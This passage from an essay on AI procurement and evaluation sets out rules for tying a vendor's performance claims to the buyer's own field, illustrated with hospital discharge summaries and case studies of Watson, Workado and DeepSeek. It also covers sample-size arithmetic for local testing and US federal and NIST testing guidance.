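Requiring substantiation delays products much less than requiring approval before sale, because a company can start selling immediately as long as it doesn't claim more than it knows. Workado can still offer its detector without an accuracy figure. It could also advertise 98% accuracy on research abstracts if it had good evidence and made clear that the figure didn't apply to marketing copy. Small companies will find testing harder to afford than OpenAI or Google, but the size of the test depends on the claim, so a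 company that can't afford to check 300,000 summaries can advertise a less impressive number.

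## Rules of evaluation that tie a claim to its field

Advertising law limits what a seller may claim, but it doesn't give a hospital or an army a way to find out whether a product will work for them. Five rules would keep a buyer from relying on a success in another field. Under them, the buyer writes down the claim, explains why a test result supports it, looks up the test's known limits, collects evidence in stages, and tries the product on its own cases. Researchers, medical journals and government agencies have each worked out some of these rules, but most buyers are free to ignore them.

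### Writing down the claim

A claim statement names the version of the system, the task, the users, the conditions and the error rate the buyer will tolerate. A hospital might write: "Version 3.2 of the product, with the prompts we approved on 1 March, drafts discharge summaries for adult surgical patients from our own records. A ward doctor reads each draft before signing it. At most 1 draft in 100 contains an error that could change a patient's treatment." Test results for version 3.1 or for children's records don't directly support that claim, and a mathematical proof is much less relevant to it.

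Reynolds's five points of comparison between a test and its use cover most of the statement. The part about tolerated error comes from Salaudeen and colleagues, who advise everyone involved to decide the largest risk they will accept before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, a committee that has just seen an error rate of 4% may persuade itself that 4% was always acceptable.

The acceptable error rate depends on how well people do the job now. An AI system that makes serious errors in 1% of its summaries is an improvement if ward doctors make them in 3% of theirs, but worse if doctors make them in only 0.2%. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* also uses the status quo as the baseline. A hospital has to measure its existing error rate before it installs the system, because afterwards it may have no summaries that doctors wrote without AI.

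Many Chinese hospitals published too little about their use of DeepSeek for an outsider to work out exactly what they were claiming. Jiang and colleagues found that the hospitals didn't specify the model version for 55% of the 58 deployments, or the medical specialty for 71%. Without those details, a reader couldn't tell which published studies, if any, had tested a similar system on similar patients.

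A claim statement takes little effort to write and is easy to weaken. As with Pieces' "severe hallucination rate", much depends on how the seller defines an error, and a buyer in a hurry may accept a narrow definition. The statement also provides no evidence, only a description of what evidence would be relevant.

### Explaining why the test supports the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim concerns a directly measurable *criterion*, such as the error rate in discharge summaries, or an abstract *construct*, such as reasoning ability. They then ask whether the test measured what the claim is about.

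Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer who claims that a high-scoring model can answer other questions of the same kind has to show that GPQA covers those subjects properly and that the result holds in other settings. A developer who claims that the model would pass a doctoral qualifying exam also has to show that GPQA scores predict exam results. They found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA.

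The claim that the model will diagnose patients accurately because it "reasons" well is harder to support. Somebody would have to show that GPQA measures scientific reasoning and not mainly memorized facts, and that diagnosis relies on the same kind of reasoning. Psychologists do this with a *nomological network*, a map of how abstract abilities relate to each other and to measurable results. They have drawn such maps for human intelligence, but Salaudeen and colleagues say AI researchers still lack one.

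#### How often benchmark makers make the argument

*Measuring what Matters* examined how often the makers of a benchmark explain what its scores mean, as a buyer might hope they would. It searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the selected papers using a standard set of questions.

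Just over half the papers (53.4%) presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability in question, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, so readers of the rest couldn't tell whether a two-point lead was due to chance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

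Small choices in a benchmark's design can limit what it predicts. The review gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score is therefore little evidence of how well it handles larger numbers. The reviewers judged another benchmark, GSM8K, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but wanted more clarity where people use it to test logical reasoning.

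These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, though product announcements often cite these benchmarks.

The review ends with a checklist for benchmark makers, who are supposed to publish their answers and explain any item they skip. Buyers can ask sellers the same questions. But a good answer is only an argument, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings of such arguments subjective. Two careful committees could disagree about whether GPQA supports a particular medical claim. The method is more useful for rejecting irrelevant evidence than for approving a product.

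### Reading the benchmark's own warnings

Some benchmark makers state what their test can't show. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007) is a database of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Researchers use it to test whether a program can tell if two pictures show the same person. Its creators say on its website that they published it to help research, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment".

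The database's creators give several reasons. The database has very few children, no babies, few people over 80 and relatively few women, and some ethnic groups are missing altogether. Poor lighting and low resolution are rare. They add that it is very difficult to predict from results on pairs of photographs how well a program will pick one person out of many.

The difficulty is partly that false matches increase with the number of photographs searched. Suppose a program wrongly matches two different people once in 1,000 comparisons. At an office door, where it compares each visitor with one stored photograph, it will let in about one impostor in 1,000. If the police use it to search 100,000 photographs for a suspect, it will produce about 100 false matches. In one test, programs that had scored above 95% on the database found the right person among a million other faces only 35–75% of the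 time.

SAFR, which sells face-recognition software, nonetheless reports 99.687% accuracy on the database and calls its figures "indicative of real-world algorithm performance". SAFR calculated these figures after correcting known labelling errors, although the database's creators ask users to leave the errors in so that results stay comparable. SAFR also cites a high ranking from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. This ranking is better evidence, and the creators refer readers to NIST's tests.

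Nobody has to obey such a warning, and most buyers will see it only if they look up the original source. Benchmark makers also can't foresee every use. If they don't mention hospitals, that doesn't mean they consider the test suitable for use there.

### Collecting evidence in stages

In medicine, a cautious buyer can test an AI system in four stages, from old records to live patients, and each stage can reveal problems that the earlier ones can't.

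A *retrospective* test runs the system on old records whose outcomes are known. No patient is at risk, and the test may take only days. But old records can contain information that wasn't available when the prediction would have been made. A program meant to predict blood poisoning at 9 a.m. may look excellent because the record includes antibiotics that a doctor ordered at noon, after spotting the infection. Much research on language models doesn't test them on real records at all. Jiang and colleagues cite a review by Bedi and colleagues of 519 studies of such models in health care, of which only 5% used real patient data.

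In *silent running*, the system receives live data, but the staff treating patients don't see its answers. Researchers can see how it handles half-finished notes and late laboratory results, and compare its answers with what happened later, but they still can't tell how a nurse would react to an alarm.

A *supervised pilot* can show that. A few wards use the system while clinicians still make every decision, and someone records when they follow it, when they overrule it and how long checking takes. Bean's chatbot users lost many of the right answers the model had given them, which neither of the earlier stages would have detected.

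*Monitoring* continues for as long as the system is in use, because patients, staff and software all change. Hospitals have little established practice to copy. In a NIST report on monitoring deployed AI systems, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices and validated methods as still in their early stages.

Medical researchers have written reporting standards for most of these stages. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test prediction models, often on existing records. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in live care, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomized trials. Under CONSORT-AI, trial reports should include the version of the system tested, the skills its users needed and the errors it made, which together are close to a claim statement.

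However, these standards only cover what researchers should report when they publish a study, and don't require a hospital to run one. A hospital that installs a chatbot without a trial has no paper to submit, so it breaks no reporting standard. Testing a system in stages can also mislead a hospital, because the wards that volunteer for a pilot are often keener and better staffed than those that get the system later.

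### Testing on the buyer's own cases

Buyers can protect themselves most directly against credit transfer by testing the product on their own cases, which the seller has never seen. A hospital could draw discharge summaries at random from the past three months, have the system write its own versions, and ask doctors to grade both sets without knowing which is which. Random selection matters because staff who choose the cases tend to pick tidy records or famous puzzles.

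#### How many cases are enough

Suppose the system makes a serious error in a share p of cases. The chance that n independent cases all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. A claim that the error rate is below 1% needs 300 cases without an error, and a claim that it is below 0.1% needs 3,000. If the doctors find an error or two, the hospital needs more cases to support the same claim.

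| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for 1% | Cases needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |

At five minutes a case, checking 300 takes 25 hours and checking 3,000 takes 250.

Good products can also easily fail a small test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the tolerated rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. If the hospital checks 630 cases and allows two errors, the chance rises to 39%. The hospital has to set the number of cases and permitted errors beforehand. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

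The formula assumes that the cases represent the hospital's patients. If only 30 of the 300 are children, a clean result supports an upper limit of only about 10% on the error rate for children. The formula also assumes that the doctors notice every error. If they notice only 80% of errors, 300 clean cases support an upper limit of 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%. 300 notes about the same 20 patients are much weaker evidence than notes about 300 patients, because one misunderstanding can affect many of the notes.

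#### Contract terms for new versions

A test covers only one version of a model, and the seller may replace that version without the buyer noticing. A contract can require the seller to give notice before any change, keep the tested version available for a fixed period, and let the buyer repeat its test and leave without penalty if the new version fails. It should also forbid the seller from training on the test cases, because the model may then pass later tests from memory.

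Small buyers may lack the bargaining power to get all of this. A clinic that pays for ten accounts will probably have to accept the standard terms, though it can still rerun its test when it hears of an update.

### US purchasing guidance and NIST's drafts

American federal agencies have had some written rules of this kind since April 2025, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda on AI. Before deploying a system for a "high-impact" use, one that significantly affects people's rights or safety, agencies had to test it in a way that reflected expected real-world results. They also had to monitor it afterwards. An agency that couldn't inspect a model could query it and study the answers instead. Under the memorandum on purchasing, agencies were to write regular monitoring into contracts and have sellers give notice before adding new AI features.

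An agency's chief AI officer could waive the testing requirement, and the memoranda did not cover national security systems. For the armed forces, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that sellers take part in tests before the Pentagon awards a contract, that the tests use tasks and conditions specific to military work, and that testing continue after deployment. The proposal is not policy, and the Pentagon's 30-day rule leaves little time for such testing unless testers prepare test cases in advance.

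NIST has been drafting more detailed advice. In a list of open research questions, it says that some evaluation results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting", which fairly describes credit transfer. In January 2026 it published a first draft on running automated benchmarks and took comments until the end of March. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST concedes that such tests can't meet every purpose but suggests they are useful to organizations short of time or expertise. NIST's *New Report* introduces a companion publication on statistical models for benchmark results.

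One response to the January draft, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), presents research on the reliability of AI agents. Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose both score 80%, but one always solves the same 80 tasks in 100, while the other has an 80% chance on every task. An office can have people do the 20 tasks that the first agent always fails, but it never knows which of the second agent's results to check.

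NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is the draft closest to a claim statement. It describes a four-stage method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), in which an organization starts from its own goals and assembles tests to measure what matters to it. The draft came out in August, and comments closed on 6 October. Corporate Compliance Insights' *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* emphasizes the method's flexibility. That flexibility suits the wide variety of AI uses, but it also lets an organization design tests that are easy to pass.

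NIST is also preparing a proposal for a formal testing standard. As of NIST's 30 July update, the proposal was still an outline and was not going to focus on specific methods. NIST's latest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), announced on 24 November, concerns uplift, which usually means how much better people perform with a system than without it. All this advice is voluntary, and a hospital manager can't yet look up a federal standard for how many cases are enough to test a triage system.

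The agency has also begun testing models itself. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that the agency's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July, grades models in selected areas on data that only NIST holds. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program will start with models that handle both images and text. Keeping the data secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but a buyer still needs to test the model on its own cases, because NIST's tasks may not resemble the buyer's work.

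### When outside evidence may count

Under these rules, a headline success in another field can still be a good reason to run a trial, because little is lost if the product fails. A hospital that has time to test only two of twelve products may sensibly choose those built on the models with the best general scores. If both fail on the hospital's own cases, it has wasted perhaps 50 hours of doctors' time.

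Evidence from one field can count for more in another if somebody has tested the link between them. Salaudeen and colleagues accept that if Olympiad scores reliably predict accuracy on textbook algebra, people may use them to predict it, even if nobody agrees on what ability the Olympiad measures. The same would be true of GPQA and medical diagnosis. To test that link, researchers would need results on both from many systems, and would then have to predict the diagnostic accuracy of new systems before measuring it.

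Such a link may not hold for a model much stronger than those in the study, or for different kinds of patients. It also has to predict an error rate, not just a ranking. Some links fail when researchers test them, as Bean and colleagues found with medical exam questions.

Even a close link between general scores and results in a particular field usually justifies a smaller test rather than no test. If general scores have closely predicted a hospital's own results for ten earlier models, the hospital might check 300 cases for an eleventh instead of 3,000, and monitor the first months of use more carefully.

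### Objections

#### Cost and delay

Testing costs money that small organizations may not have. For common tasks the cost is modest, since 25 hours of a doctor's time costs far less than the $62.1 million that MD Anderson spent. Small clinics can also share the work. If ten clinics check 30 cases each and find no errors, they have good evidence that their combined error rate is below 1%. But a clinic with unusual patients can rely only on its own 30 cases, which are good evidence only that its error rate is below about 10%.

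Testing is harder for rare conditions. A hospital that sees 20 cases of a disease a year would need 15 years to collect 300. It has to rely on evidence from other hospitals, or use the system only where a specialist checks every answer.

Delay can also do harm, as in the earlier example of a tool that prevents 20 errors a month. But not every stage takes long. The first Chinese hospital to announce its use of DeepSeek did so three weeks after R1 came out, which was long enough to check 300 old cases, though not to run a proper pilot. Silent running can continue while lawyers negotiate the contract.

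Salaudeen and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the possible harm, with independent replication for uses like medical triage and much lighter requirements for a puzzle game. They also allow a buyer to adopt a system provisionally despite known gaps, if the buyer limits the damage those gaps could do and sets a date to reassess it. A hospital could reasonably adopt scheduling software on those terms within a week.

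#### Unlimited uses

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything people might ask it. Companies that sell such models could fairly object that requiring a separate claim for each use would take away the product's main advantage, its generality. A lawyer may use the same chatbot to translate a letter, check a spreadsheet and plan a birthday party, and it would be unreasonable to demand a test for each task.

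A buyer only has to test the uses in which an undetected mistake would be serious. A hospital, for example, can approve discharge summaries after a test, allow letters and translations without one, and prohibit dosage advice until someone has tested that too. These limits are hard to enforce because a chat window accepts any question. Staff who find the tool good at letters will eventually ask it about doses, carrying their trust from one task to another. The hospital can sample the questions staff actually ask, with suitable privacy protections, and test the tool on the risky ones that come up often.

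#### Rapid version changes

If a seller releases a new model every month, a hospital that repeats a 300-case test each time will spend 300 hours a year on testing. By the time a thorough trial ends, the tested version may no longer be on sale.

When the system gives a short answer, such as a diagnosis or a level of urgency, the buyer can avoid most of that work by running both versions on the same cases. If they differ on only 12 of 300, doctors need to judge only those 12. This doesn't work as well for long texts, in which every sentence may be different. The buyer can also keep the old version, but would then miss improvements and perhaps security fixes.

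*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues more broadly that AI governance should rest on continuing evaluation with a basis in law, instead of occasional technical tests. Continuing evaluation suits products that change every month better than a single approval does. The Federation of American Scientists says there is no consensus on how often to retest and asks the Pentagon to study the question. Until there is one, a buyer can at least retest whenever the version, the patients or the task changes.

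### Watson, Workado and DeepSeek under the rules

The three cases show how early the rules could have helped. They would mostly have exposed missing evidence, which does not prove that a product was bad. DeepSeek may have worked well in some of the hospitals that published nothing about it. A buyer also has to act on what it learns, and MD Anderson was slow to do so.

| Case | Rule | What it would have exposed | When |
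|---|---|---|---|
| Watson at MD Anderson | Explain why the test supports the claim | Quiz clues tested neither reading patients' notes nor choosing treatments | Before the first contract in June 2012 |
| Watson at MD Anderson | Test on the buyer's own cases | The team struggled to extract usable facts from doctors' notes | Early in the project, before the hospital added more cancers |
| Watson for Oncology | Test on the buyer's own cases | Some advice did not fit local practice or insurance | Before purchase; a Danish hospital found a poor fit this way |
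| Workado | Explain why the test supports the claim | The 98.3% came from research abstracts; the best result on other text was 74.5% | Before the first advertisement, from results the students had published |
| DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals | Write down the claim | Most announcements gave no version or specialty | On the day of each announcement |
| DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals | Collect evidence in stages | Almost no published research covered clinical cases, and few hospitals reported results of their own | In February 2025, before the first installations |
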